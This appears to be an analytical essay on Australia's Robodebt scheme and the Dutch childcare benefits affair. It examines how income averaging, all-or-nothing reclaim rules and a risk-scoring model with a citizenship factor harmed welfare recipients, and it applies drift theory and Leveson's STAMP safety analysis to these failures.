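By July 2015 Human Services was running a pilot in which staff applied the averages by hand. According to a draft brief from that month, 60% of recipients had not responded, and the department had raised debts against them from the tax data. The department automated the process once it had built the software. By the end of 2016 the press and the public were questioning the scheme's accuracy and legality. The department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with law and policy, and the department resumed it.

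From 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor then sitting on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set aside several averaged debts as having no legal basis. The department did not appeal, and the scheme continued. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions, found that parts of the process did not comply with social security law. In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone and conceded a Federal Court test case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued for a debt.

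Sources count the people affected differently. Bill Shorten, the minister who announced the Royal Commission, said unlawful debts were raised against 433,000 people, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*. Shah's summary gives 381,000, which is the number of people from whom the government took money. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* says the scheme recovered A$1.76 billion, but that is almost certainly the total of the debts raised, since refunds came to a little over A$720 million.

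The government settled a class action in 2020. Besides refunds and cancelled debts, the settlement included A$112 million in compensation for 400,000 people, or A$280 each if divided evenly. The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026 (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. With costs, the second settlement comes to A$548.5 million, which brings the government's total bill to more than A$2.4 billion for a scheme that the cabinet committee had expected to save A$1.2 billion.

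AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government also planned to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, and that they were due by the end of 2026. Without the exemption, the compensation might have counted as income and reduced a claimant's benefit.

### What two inquiries found that officials knew

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission. In her 2023 report she found the scheme flawed from the outset, because it did not follow the Social Security Act's calculation method and often gave wrong results. She also concluded that the cabinet paper had omitted both averaging and the legal obstacle to it. In her view, officials misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by supplying a new, incorrect legal opinion that a lawyer had written under pressure. The sealed chapter on the six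 people she referred included findings of dishonesty or knowing deception against several of them.

The NACC upheld less of this. It had to decide whether particular acts were corrupt, and it needed evidence strong enough to support so serious a charge. Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner in charge, agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of serious maladministration but held that maladministration is not necessarily corruption. She found two officials, Withnell and Wilson, corrupt and cleared four people, including Morrison and the former head of Human Services.

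Withnell told the Royal Commission that Human Services had dropped averaging before the scheme began, but he told the NACC that he had expected only the old kind of averaging, after a full investigation, to remain. Kilgour rejected both accounts, largely because investigating about 867,000 cases by hand in three years would have taken a vast increase in staff, which nobody had planned, and because the promised savings depended on applying averages automatically to people who did not reply. Withnell had also edited the July 2015 brief that described raising debts this way.

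Kilgour was less certain that Withnell had meant to deceive the cabinet committee. Two colleagues in the compliance branch believed averaging was lawful, and she thought they might have convinced him by 26 February. Withnell may therefore have believed in the scheme, even though he lied about it to a department that did not.

Wilson was one of the people he misled. Yet she never checked whether Human Services had kept its assurance, even though one of her officials asked her in late 2015 and again in 2016 whether they should warn the minister that the scheme might need legislation. According to the NACC, when the Ombudsman asked for legal advice in February 2017, she left the 2014 advice out of the first reply. The second reply included it, but also made three claims she knew were misleading: that Human Services had revised its use of averaging after the 2015 objections, that Social Services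 had then dropped its view that the law had to change, and that the 2014 advice was about a different proposal.

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said that the findings cleared him of misleading cabinet and supported his evidence that averaging was a long-standing practice. He blamed Social Services for withholding its advice and thought that "a very different history would have emerged" if it had not. Kilgour accepted that a minister busy with weeks of budget meetings would rely on his department's paperwork, and she blamed the departments for what the cabinet paper left out. Morrison's defence is weaker on two points. First, according to the Royal Commission, the February brief acknowledged that the scheme would require new legislation, so he had received that warning once, before it disappeared from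 the March papers. Second, the long-standing practice was to average after an officer had investigated, and Robodebt removed the investigation.

*NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, disputes the NACC's reading. It objects to the private hearings and argues that the investigators believed self-serving accounts. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first settlement, leaned towards blunder over conspiracy. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. Kilgour quotes him with approval. But Murphy wrote before the Royal Commission's evidence came out, and by Kilgour's own findings his presumption no longer holds for the two officials she judged corrupt.

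### Drift into failure

Rasmussen's 1997 paper describes work as moving within a space with three limits. The organization cannot cover its costs beyond the first, staff cannot manage the workload beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push away from the economic limit, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Together these pressures move work towards the safety limit, which is usually the hardest to see. Safety campaigns push the other way. When a system has several layers of protection, a breach in one may have no visible effect, so people can cross a limit without knowing it.

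Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) describes what gradual drift looks like from the inside. His central example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000 and killed all 88 people aboard after a screw mechanism in the tail wore out. Early in the aircraft type's life, mechanics greased that part about every 300 flight hours. The airline lengthened the interval in several steps until it was roughly 2,550 hours. Each extension was modest relative to the previous interval, and aircraft kept landing safely, so nobody had an obvious reason to refuse the next one.

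Dekker calls such decisions locally rational, meaning that they made sense given what people knew, wanted and feared at the time. In cases of drift, he looks for competition over scarce resources, small steps, sensitivity to starting conditions, technology that its users do not fully understand, and protective bodies that end up contributing to the drift.

### Where drift fits Robodebt

The pressures on Human Services closely match those in Rasmussen's diagram. The department had a backlog it could never clear, a government that wanted savings, and exhausted staff. Witnesses told the NACC that Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary above Withnell, bullied subordinates and that few dared bring her bad news. She had died before either inquiry could question her, and some of those witnesses had an interest in blaming her, but several people gave similar accounts. Withnell said he was already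 tired by 2014. Kilgour thought Withnell had most likely been deceitful because Golightly's demands had worn him down.

The reasoning in the compliance branch looks like drift too. Its staff knew little social security law and went by what the department had always done. Averaging had long been acceptable when an officer lacked the information for a proper assessment. The staff thought it was also a last resort when a recipient did not answer a letter, because the officer lacked the information then too. This sounds reasonable but ignores the fact that officers had previously gone looking for the missing information. In Vaughan's terms, the change would be a normalization of deviance, in which an exception becomes routine.

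The Ombudsman's April 2017 report is a good example of a protective body helping a process continue. Human Services could cite it as an independent review that found the scheme lawful, and anyone with doubts had to argue against it. But officials had left the relevant advice out of one reply to the reviewer and misdescribed it in the next. In Dekker's account, protective bodies usually fail because they depend on the industry's own information or come to share its assumptions, which can happen without anyone lying.

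### Where drift fails

Drift happens through a series of steps, but Robodebt changed in a single step in 2015. One budget measure raised the number of cases more than tenfold and ended the investigation of each one. No department had, for example, tried averaging without an investigation on 40,000 cases, found the results tolerable, and then expanded to 60,000. The pilot could have been a smaller step, but it began after the cabinet committee had approved the full scheme, and nobody treated its 60% non-response rate as a reason to stop.

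Drift also assumes that people cannot easily see the limit they are approaching. But officials at Social Services had described the limit in writing by December 2014, and Wilson repeated it to Human Services the following February. Withnell's assurance about averaging makes sense only if he knew what limit her department had set.

A defender of the drift account could reply that the warning was weak. The formal legal advice was one sentence containing the word "may", the blunter policy advice stayed within Social Services for weeks, and Human Services staff had found a provision they thought allowed averaging. Officials often disagree about the law, and those who lose the argument have not necessarily acted in bad faith. This seems right about the compliance branch up to the end of January 2015. But the standard remedy for such a disagreement is to get proper legal advice. Kilgour thought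 competent independent advice would very likely have stopped the scheme from going ahead without new legislation, if it went ahead at all. Instead, the disagreement ended when one side falsely said there was nothing left to dispute.

Dekker's theory of drift is more informative if it covers only people who did not know they were crossing a limit. Nearly every act makes sense to the person doing it, including most frauds, so a theory that covered every locally rational act would fit any scandal. It would cover even the lie, which perhaps got a frightened and tired man through a bad week. The narrower theory accounts for how the compliance branch came to think averaging was harmless. It probably also accounts for Wilson's failure to check in 2015 and 2016, which was ordinary neglect by someone who believed she had settled the matter. It doesn't account for the assurance of February 2015 or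 the replies to the Ombudsman two years later.

Raising debts on averages alone breached the Act from the first letter, whatever the people running the scheme believed. Roughly speaking, most of them had drifted into thinking it was lawful.

### Debt by design

*Debt by design*, a 2021 article by Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar at the Australian National University, traces the fault to Robodebt's design and asks in its subtitle whether the scheme was a policy fiasco "or was it something worse". There is strong evidence that the debts were "by design" in the sense that the scheme produced false debts when it worked as planned. People who draw benefits for part of a year often have casual or interrupted work, for which an average is least accurate, and the department's own figures had shown that averaging would inflate the total. Neither inquiry's findings give much support to the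 other sense, that officials set out to invent debts, since the compliance staff seem to have thought that most of the people they pursued owed money.

Elise Bant, a professor of private law at the University of Western Australia, argues that an organization shows its intentions in the systems of conduct it adopts and runs. Her theory of "systems intentionality", developed mainly for companies, identifies those intentions by asking what a system has to do in order to work. Robodebt could meet its savings target only if the department raised debts against large numbers of people who had not replied, without finding out what they had earned. On Bant's approach, the organization intended this, even if the officials who designed the letters, the software and the budget each thought their own part was harmless.

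Bant's approach fills a gap in drift theory by allowing a judgment on the department as well as on its two dishonest officials. But every large system has side effects that its owners can predict, and a theory that infers intention from results could imply that a hospital intends its infections. The approach is more convincing when an organization knows about an effect and keeps the system anyway. The decision to resume in 2017, after months of public complaint about false debts, is therefore better evidence of the department's intention than the launch in 2015, when many of its staff had not yet seen the effects.

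### Why it lasted four years

Drift, like most accident theories, is mainly about how an organization reaches the point of failure. Robodebt also needs an explanation of why it lasted so long. An airliner that loses its tail controls comes down within hours, whereas Robodebt went on failing in public from late 2016 to late 2019.

*Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2022) presents a model, based on systems thinking and research into the limits of what organizations can do, that separately explains how Robodebt started, what sustained it and how it lost its legitimacy. The separation is useful because the causes differed at each stage. Backlog and budget pressure started the scheme. A favorable report from the Ombudsman, and a rule that left each recipient to contest the debt alone, helped to sustain it. It ended when courts and the government's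 own senior lawyer examined the legal question that officials had avoided in 2015. Because the model was built from this one case, fitting the case doesn't test it, and it would have to explain other automated programs before anyone could rely on it for prediction.

Clarke, Michael and Abbas take a compatible view in *Robodebt* (2024), treating the scheme as a sociotechnical failure of a public-sector information system. On that view, automation mattered even though the calculation was trivial. An officer who averaged by hand had already spoken to the recipient and seen the file, and could notice that the recipient had stopped working in December. The automated process removed this chance to notice and made it affordable to send hundreds of thousands of letters.

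## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: what the law caused and what the risk model caused

Robodebt removed the officers who might have noticed a mistake. The Dutch tax administration kept officers to review the benefit applications that a statistical model had scored as risky, but tens of thousands of parents still got into financial trouble. The model did discriminate, as many accounts of the affair emphasize, but how much a family lost depended on the law and on how officials and judges interpreted it. Some families lost their benefit before the model existed, and others lost it through investigations that did not depend on the model.

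### A benefit paid in advance

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim part of the cost of registered childcare from the state. In 2020 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, put the number of households receiving this benefit at about 583,000. The share the state pays falls as income rises, from 96% for low-income households to 33.3% for high earners, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The state also caps the hourly price used to calculate the benefit. The 2019 cap was €8.02 for day care and €6.15 for a childminder, according to Staatsblad (2018), the official gazette.

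The benefit covers only part of the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. This gives them a reason to care about the price and the number of hours. It also makes fraud harder, because an agency that bills for care nobody received needs the parent to pay part of the false invoice or pretend to have paid it. Checking whether parents had paid their share was therefore a sensible control.

The state pays the benefit monthly and in advance. Rijksoverheid's *Verbetertraject kinderopvangtoeslag* (2019), a government letter to parliament, explains that the payments are based partly on parents' own estimates of their income and hours of care, and that the tax administration calculates the final entitlement after the year ends. By then most families had passed the money on to the childcare provider, so they had to repay any reclaimed amount from their other income.

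### The all-or-nothing reclaim

Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000 and the parent is entitled to a benefit covering 80% of it, or €9,600. The parent owes the remaining €2,400 but pays only €2,000, so the provider is still owed €400.

| Euros | All-or-nothing | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Costs invoiced | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Costs paid | 11,600 | 11,600 |
| Benefit received | 9,600 | 9,600 |
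| Benefit due | 0 | 9,280 |
| Reclaim | 9,600 | 320 |

The proportional reclaim is the benefit percentage times the unpaid amount, 0.8 × €400 = €320. The all-or-nothing reclaim is the same percentage times the whole cost, 0.8 × €12,000 = €9,600, or 30 times as much. The ratio is the total cost divided by the unpaid amount, so the smaller the parent's shortfall, the more disproportionate the reclaim. In a case decided in April 2019, the tax administration had reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a difference of €115, according to the tax publisher Nextens. The difference was between €115 and €215, depending on which statement the administration used, and the judge thought the parent's bank statements showed that the invoices had been paid.

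The rule also hit poor families harder. With the same €12,000 bill, a parent on the 96% rate had to pay only €480 themselves but could lose €11,520 by missing part of it, while a parent on the 33.3% rate could lose about €4,000. Larger reclaims could also bring harsher treatment. Amnesty International describes how parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters received a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", by default if they owed more than €3,000. The second label barred them from repaying in installments. In the earlier example, a parent with the fraud label would exceed that threshold with a reclaim of €9,600 but not with one of €320.

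### How officials and judges read the statute

Article 1.5 of the Childcare Act gives parents a claim to benefit toward the childcare costs they have to pay, and article 1.7 makes the amount depend on their means and the cost of care. Officials required parents to prove those costs and set the benefit at nil if the proof of payment fell short, though no article stated that a parent who had paid 97% of the costs was entitled to nothing. Under article 26 of the general act on income-dependent benefits, the recipient then owed the reclaim "in its entirety". If officials had read article 1.7 proportionally, article 26 would have done little harm in the example, because the entire reclaim would have been €320.

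The judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing approach from 2011. Van Ettekoven, who headed the division, later attributed this to the wording of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time. He also admitted that the judges had kept to a strict approach for too long. Finance ministry officials discussed softening the rule in late 2012 but dropped the idea after an unfavorable ruling that December. They took it up again with another ministry two years later, and the talks petered out. In May 2019, Ministerie van Financiën's *Notitie n.a.v. uitspraak Raad van State over kinderopvangtoeslag* (2019), an internal note for the responsible junior minister, still held that a parent who had not paid in full had no right even to a proportional benefit.

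The Council changed course in two rulings on 23 October 2019. One reinterpreted article 1.7, so that a parent who had paid part of the costs could keep part of the benefit. In the other case, the administration had reclaimed €34,566 for 2010 from a mother of five on a minimum income. Two people at her childminding agency had applied in her name and received the money in the agency's account. A criminal court had convicted both, and hardly any of the agreed childcare had taken place, but the administration held that she still owed the whole amount. The Council decided that article 26 left room to reduce or waive a reclaim, and that the administration had to weigh the consequences for the family.

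The judges did this by reinterpreting existing articles, without waiting for parliament to amend them, so saying that the law caused the harm is a little too simple. But the old reading was not unreasonable. Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), in *Afdeling gaat om*, a commentary on the second ruling, welcomed the outcome but still thought full repayment was the most logical reading of article 26. Parliament had written a harsh repayment provision, while the harsh reading of article 1.7 came mainly from officials and judges.

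In December 2019 the finance ministry adopted the first ruling as general policy. Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019) sets the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent has paid on time. In its example, a parent on the 90% rate leaves €500 of a €10,000 bill unpaid and has to return €450. The same method gives €320 for the parent in the table.

*Herberekening kinderopvangtoeslag 2014 conform Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (Drahmann and Jongkind, 2020) discusses a case decided under the new rule. A mother's childcare had cost €17,500 in 2014, and the provider had received €14,291 of it. The administration had set her benefit at zero, but in February 2020 the Council set it at €11,007. During 2014 the administration had also withheld €8,265 of her advance to settle earlier reclaims, more than twice the unpaid amount. She argued that she couldn't pay the full bill because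 she hadn't received the full advance. If she was right, the earlier reclaims helped cause the new one.

### What the risk-classification model did

The tax administration adopted the model in 2013. Its developers compared past applications that officials had found correct with ones they had found incorrect, and chose several dozen risk factors. An application received points for each factor whose criteria it met, according to the factor's weight. The total was its risk score, so applications that more closely resembled earlier incorrect ones scored higher. The model also had a self-learning element that could adjust its scoring without a programmer making the change.

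The administration approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. It immediately suspended benefit payments for the applications it sent for review. The official could ask for more evidence and label the application fraudulent, but received no explanation of the score. Amnesty International calls the model a black box for this reason. However, a weighted sum of a few dozen factors is not especially hard to explain, so the opacity probably came more from what the administration chose to show its staff than from the mathematics.

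One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", so two applications that differed only in whether the applicant was Dutch received scores that differed by that factor's weight. This did not change the outcome for an applicant far below the cut-off, but for one just below it, not being Dutch was enough to bring an investigation and a suspension.

The Dutch government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is a weak reply, because "not Dutch" describes a person's nationality even if the model didn't distinguish Ghanaians from Germans. The government could more plausibly have argued that officials must check non-citizens' residence status because only lawful residents qualify, but that check is different from treating a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign that an application contains mistakes.

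The training data raise two further problems. First, the examples of incorrect applications came from earlier decisions by officials. If officials had checked some groups more closely, they would have found more errors there, and a model trained on their findings would have sent them back to the same groups. The design made this possible, but the size of any such effect can't be determined from the design alone. Second, "incorrect" covered missing signatures as well as claims for invented children. Even a model that predicted errors accurately would have flagged many people who had made small ones, and the all-or-nothing rule could then have cost them a year's benefit.

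The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began to investigate after a tip in April 2017 about dual nationality, according to its later decision to impose a fine. In July 2020 it found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, both in the risk model and in searches for organized fraud. The fine was €2.75 million. According to the trade magazine Computable, it also covered the records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which the administration should have erased in January 2014 but continued to keep and use.

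### Investigations of whole groups, and the fraud list

In 2014 the administration stopped paying benefits to 235 parents who used a childminding agency it suspected of organizing fraud. The parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, and Nextens reports that officials didn't tell them which documents were needed. Some had to repay more than €10,000. Using the agency was enough to bring a parent under suspicion, without any risk score. The team behind such cases looked for "facilitators", agencies and advisers who might be filing false claims for many people at once.

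Officials also selected groups by nationality without the model. In one case described by the data protection authority, an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. At most 2.5% of them had given any cause for the alert. An official could run such a search with a simple database query. Staff referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

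The fraud list was separate from the risk model. The tax administration kept it in a database, known by its Dutch initials FSV, where staff recorded suspicions about individuals. The database did not calculate a score, although the list and the model could reinforce each other. Popular accounts sometimes merge the model, the list and the agency investigations into one "algorithm", which makes it hard to tell which of them harmed a given family.

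### Changing one cause at a time

The money that the administration took back can be roughly broken down as follows:

reclaims = applications checked × share found short × average reclaim

The tax administration's capacity and political priorities largely determined how many applications it checked. The risk model affected the share of checked applications found to be faulty, because it was meant to pick out faulty applications more often than random selection would. The law, as officials and judges interpreted it, determined how much each parent had to repay.

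With the same model and a proportional repayment rule, officials would have checked the same people and non-citizens would have come under suspicion just as often, but the average reclaim would have been far smaller. Families would still have gone without payments during an investigation, which is serious for a household living from month to month, but a parent with a €400 shortfall would not have owed €9,600.

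If the all-or-nothing rule had stayed but random checks had replaced the risk model, each parent caught would have lost just as much, but fewer would have been caught if the model was any good at finding errors. How many fewer depends on how common errors were. In the example, the all-or-nothing rule multiplied the reclaim by 30. At best, the model could have found an error in every application it selected, so its effect could have been as large only if random checks would have found errors in no more than about one application in 30. Errors were probably more common than that, because the paperwork was so fussy.

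This arithmetic leaves out the harm of discrimination. A family wrongly suspected because of its nationality suffers an injustice even if the reclaim is small or the official finds nothing wrong. Random checks would have removed that source of unequal treatment, which a proportional rule would have left in place.

The timing also suggests that the model was not the main cause. The administration reclaimed the €34,566 from the mother of five in August 2011, about two years before it adopted the model. The Council of State had begun to approve the all-or-nothing approach by then.

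A proportional rule would not have protected every parent either. In *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a review of its own rulings, the Raad van State still considered a full reclaim appropriate where a parent could account for nothing. That is reasonable if officials ask for specific documents and read what they receive. The parents in the 2014 agency investigation did not know what to send, so officials could have treated them as having proved nothing under either rule. For those families, the main cause was the decision to presume a whole group guilty, and changing the model or the reclaim formula would not have changed that decision.

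### What inquiries and scholars have blamed

The junior finance minister apologized in March 2020 in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2020). She attributed the affair to biased fraud control, a lack of humanity in the benefits service, harsh all-or-nothing rules, and heavy public and political pressure to fight fraud. She did not list the risk model as a cause, but the data protection authority had not yet published its findings.

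In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). It found that for years parents had no real chance of proving their innocence, and it called on every branch of the state involved to examine its own part. In response, the Council of State conducted a review, in which the judges concluded that they should have abandoned the all-or-nothing approach earlier and apologized for failing to protect parents. A second parliamentary inquiry looked at fraud policy and public services more widely. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), blamed the government, parliament and the courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

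Amnesty International focused on discrimination and concluded that the use of nationality in the model amounted to racial profiling. It called for a ban on using nationality or ethnicity to score people for law enforcement, and on self-learning algorithms in public decisions that affect people's rights. However, it described the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal. It also described an incentive unrelated to how the model worked. The tax administration had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods, so it gained from reclaiming benefits even when the accusation was wrong.

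Some legal scholars see the affair mainly as a failure of the checks on government. Parliament can stop a harsh policy when it writes the law or questions ministers, and judges can stop it when citizens appeal. In 2021 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, compared the Dutch affair with one in Norway, where the welfare agency had misapplied European rules on benefits for years. The Norwegian agency made at least 2,400 wrongful repayment demands, and courts convicted some 80 people of fraud who should never have been charged. A misreading of the law was enough to cause this harm, which supports the scholars' view that officials can do similar harm without a risk model if nobody corrects them.

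The scholars' account explains why the harm went on better than it explains who suffered it. Parliament and the courts let the all-or-nothing rule stand for everyone, but that does not explain why a Ghanaian parent was more likely than a Dutch one to be investigated. Amnesty's account at least partly explains this difference.

### What the figures can and cannot separate

About 26,000 parents were wrongly treated as fraudsters between 2012 and 2018, according to early estimates. By mid-2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000. Amnesty also reported payments for about 70,000 children. The 42,000 may include people who do not qualify for redress, so it is not an update of the 26,000 estimate.

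These totals count together parents with high risk scores, clients of suspected agencies, and people whose payments fell short at the end of the year. To work out the model's share, we would need to know why officials opened each family's file, what risk score it had, what they found and how much they reclaimed. The published totals don't include this information.

Figures on parents' backgrounds also can't separate the risk model's effect from other causes. The cabinet admitted after the 2020 report that parents with a foreign or second nationality were more likely to face investigation. The model's citizenship factor would produce this pattern, but so would searches by nationality and investigations of agencies with many migrant clients. Lower incomes would add to the harm, because parents who earned less received larger benefits and so faced larger reclaims. Checking a random sample of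 applications with equal care would show how often citizens and non-citizens made errors, and how far the model's selections departed from those rates.

Compensation is also a poor measure of harm. Parents received a minimum payment of €30,000 whatever they had lost. This made the payment quick to promise, but it does little to distinguish a family with a small reclaim from one that lost its home. Assessing each family's actual losses takes far longer, and the cabinet expects to miss its 2027 target. The mother whose children won their case against the State had herself received €197,092, more than six times the minimum, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard.

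## The Dutch affair analyzed as a failure of control

Changing the law or the risk model one at a time gives some idea of what each contributed to the Dutch affair, but it misses harm that arose when one department misread another's records. STAMP, Nancy Leveson's accident model, is suited to analyzing such harm, and three researchers at Delft University of Technology have applied it to the Dutch tax administration.

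### Safety as a control problem

Older methods of safety engineering look for parts that might fail, estimate how likely each failure is and combine the results. They work poorly for accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, the Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors. Engineers expected this, but nobody wrote it into the software's requirements, and the engines shut down 40 meters above the surface although no single component had failed.

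Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must always meet, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when the people and machines responsible for a constraint do not enforce it. Controls can include interlocks, written procedures, regulation, insurance, the courts and a person's own interests.

A controller is a person, organization or program that tries to keep some process within its constraints. It influences the process through control actions and learns what happened through feedback. It chooses its actions using a decision rule and a picture of the state of the process, which Leveson calls a process model, or a mental model when the controller is human. A pilot who believes the aircraft is descending when it is climbing can follow every procedure correctly and still do something dangerous. The model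 may be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is false, late or missing.

Controllers form a hierarchy. Air traffic controllers instruct a flight crew, the crew sets the autopilot, and the autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces, while information about the results travels back up. For the Dutch childcare benefit, the hierarchy ran from parliament through the ministry and the tax administration to the officials who paid or stopped the benefit. Analysts draw the hierarchy as a diagram, with downward arrows for authority and upward arrows for feedback. An arrow means only that a channel exists, and Leveson and Thomas warn that a control structure "does not assume obedience". Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller who can give an order but cannot find out whether it is safe.

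Leveson's latest statement of the theory, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. This definition makes sense for a benefits agency. Officials could have asked what would stop one Dutch department from acting on a misunderstanding of another's records, even though nobody could have usefully estimated the probability of that misunderstanding.

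### STPA and CAST

STPA applies this theory before anything has gone wrong, in four steps:

1. Analysts and stakeholders decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. Turning a hazard around gives a constraint, so "aircraft come too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".
2. Analysts draw the control structure.
3. They take each control action and ask in what circumstances it would be unsafe.
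4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe action might not take effect.

The third step relies on the fact that few actions are unsafe in themselves. Braking, for example, is necessary after landing but dangerous during takeoff. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways an action can be unsafe and claim that the list is provably complete. The aircraft examples in the table are theirs.

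| What goes wrong | Automatic aircraft brakes | A benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not act | No braking after landing | Officials never tell a parent which documents are missing |
| The controller acts when it should not, or by the wrong amount | Braking during a normal takeoff | Officials reclaim money that the parent was entitled to |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Officials suspend payments before anyone has reviewed the file |
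| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | Braking stops while the aircraft is still moving fast | A parent stays on a list of suspects after the grounds for suspicion have gone |

Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts describe an unsafe action by the actual circumstances, not by what the controller believed them to be. Analysts consider those beliefs in the fourth step, because the same unsafe action can have several explanations and a designer needs to find all of them.

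CAST analyzes a past accident by working back through the control structure as it was at the time. Leveson illustrates it with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators restarting the plant after maintenance warmed a reactor with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst pellets and gave off gas. An automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The protective devices had worked as designed. The operators had turned up the heat when it was already too high, so an investigator looking for a culprit could have stopped with them. But everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once proved this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them.

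Leveson divides such causes into three levels: what happened, who did what and how, and why the system allowed it. At the third level, managers at Moerdijk had not assigned suitably qualified operators to the restart, and regulators mostly checked that the right procedures existed on paper. She admits that one can only guess at some of the managers' reasons, because the accident report doesn't give them. CAST needs evidence of what people were thinking, which an analyst may not be able to recover years later.

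Researchers also use CAST to analyze harm that involves no equipment failure. MIT's list of STAMP studies includes a master's thesis by Braden Brower on suicide and substance abuse among US Navy sailors. Brower applied CAST to the overhaul of the aircraft carrier USS George Washington and identified flaws in how the Navy controlled those risks.

### Three faults in the tax administration

In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025) used STPA to examine the tax administration's core processes at the time of the affair. STPA normally produces scenarios that could happen, so applying it to past events requires separate evidence that those scenarios occurred. A 2021 study by the consultancy PwC provides that evidence for the monitoring list and the checkbox described below. Enbergs and colleagues found three faults and argue that safety engineers would have recognized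 all of them.

One fault was in a central database of fraud signals. Several divisions could add and update signals, each by its own standards, and caseworkers could not tell who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it. If one division recorded every anonymous tip and another recorded only suspicions it had looked into, a caseworker would have seen two similar entries that deserved very different weight. As each division's practice changed separately, the data got worse, and so did any decision that relied on it. Leveson and Thomas describe the general problem, in which several controllers act on the same process and each may assume that another has taken responsibility.

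Another fault was a feedback loop between a monitoring list and the risk models. The list contained people whom the administration suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Any signal about a listed person went through one of several risk models, which flagged it for an individual check by a caseworker. Listed people were therefore checked more often and were more likely to be found to have committed fraud, rightly or wrongly. Until 2019 the administration also used data from the list to train and test the models, so the list helped shape how they selected people for checks. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

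An example with invented numbers shows how such a loop can make two groups look different when they are not. Suppose that 1,000 parents are on the list and 1,000 are not, and that 10% of each group have made an error. Caseworkers check all the listed parents and 50 of the others, so they find 100 errors in the first group and five in the second. If the developers count unchecked applications as correct, listed parents will appear to make errors 20 times as often in the training data. If they train the model only on checked applications, the error rate will be 10% for both groups, unless caseworkers also judged listed parents more harshly. The effect of the loop depends heavily on which method the administration used, and Enbergs and colleagues do not say which it was.

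They call this a runaway loop, meaning that the process amplifies its own effects. The average of 4.8 years is good evidence that suspicion lasted a long time. It is weaker evidence of amplification, which would require earlier listings to have brought in people who would otherwise have escaped attention. Even a stable loop that kept the same people under suspicion for years would have been a serious fault, and testing the model's accuracy would probably have missed it because the test data came from the same list.

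The remaining fault was a misunderstanding about a checkbox.

### The checkbox, worked through

Some people had submitted a faulty tax return without knowing it. In their files, a box labeled "1x1" was ticked by default, before anyone had assessed the files by hand. The tick meant that the case needed further assessment, but caseworkers at the national debt collection center had received wrong information and thought it meant verified fraud. Fraudsters had no right to a personal payment plan, so these people lost that right before anyone had established fraud.

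Enbergs and colleagues diagnose only the false belief. The method can also be used to work out the rest of the loop, including the redesign.

The controller is the caseworker at the collection center, and the controlled process is a household's repayment of its debt. The control action is refusing a payment plan. The loss might be that a family cannot pay its rent, and the hazard might be that the state demands more at once than the household can afford. Refusing a plan is unsafe when nobody has established that the person committed fraud, and even refusing one to a proven fraudster may be unsafe if the household has children.

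The caseworker believed the person had committed fraud, and under the rule, people who committed fraud could not get a repayment plan. Given that belief, the caseworker applied the rule correctly, so discipline or more training in the rule would not have changed the decision.

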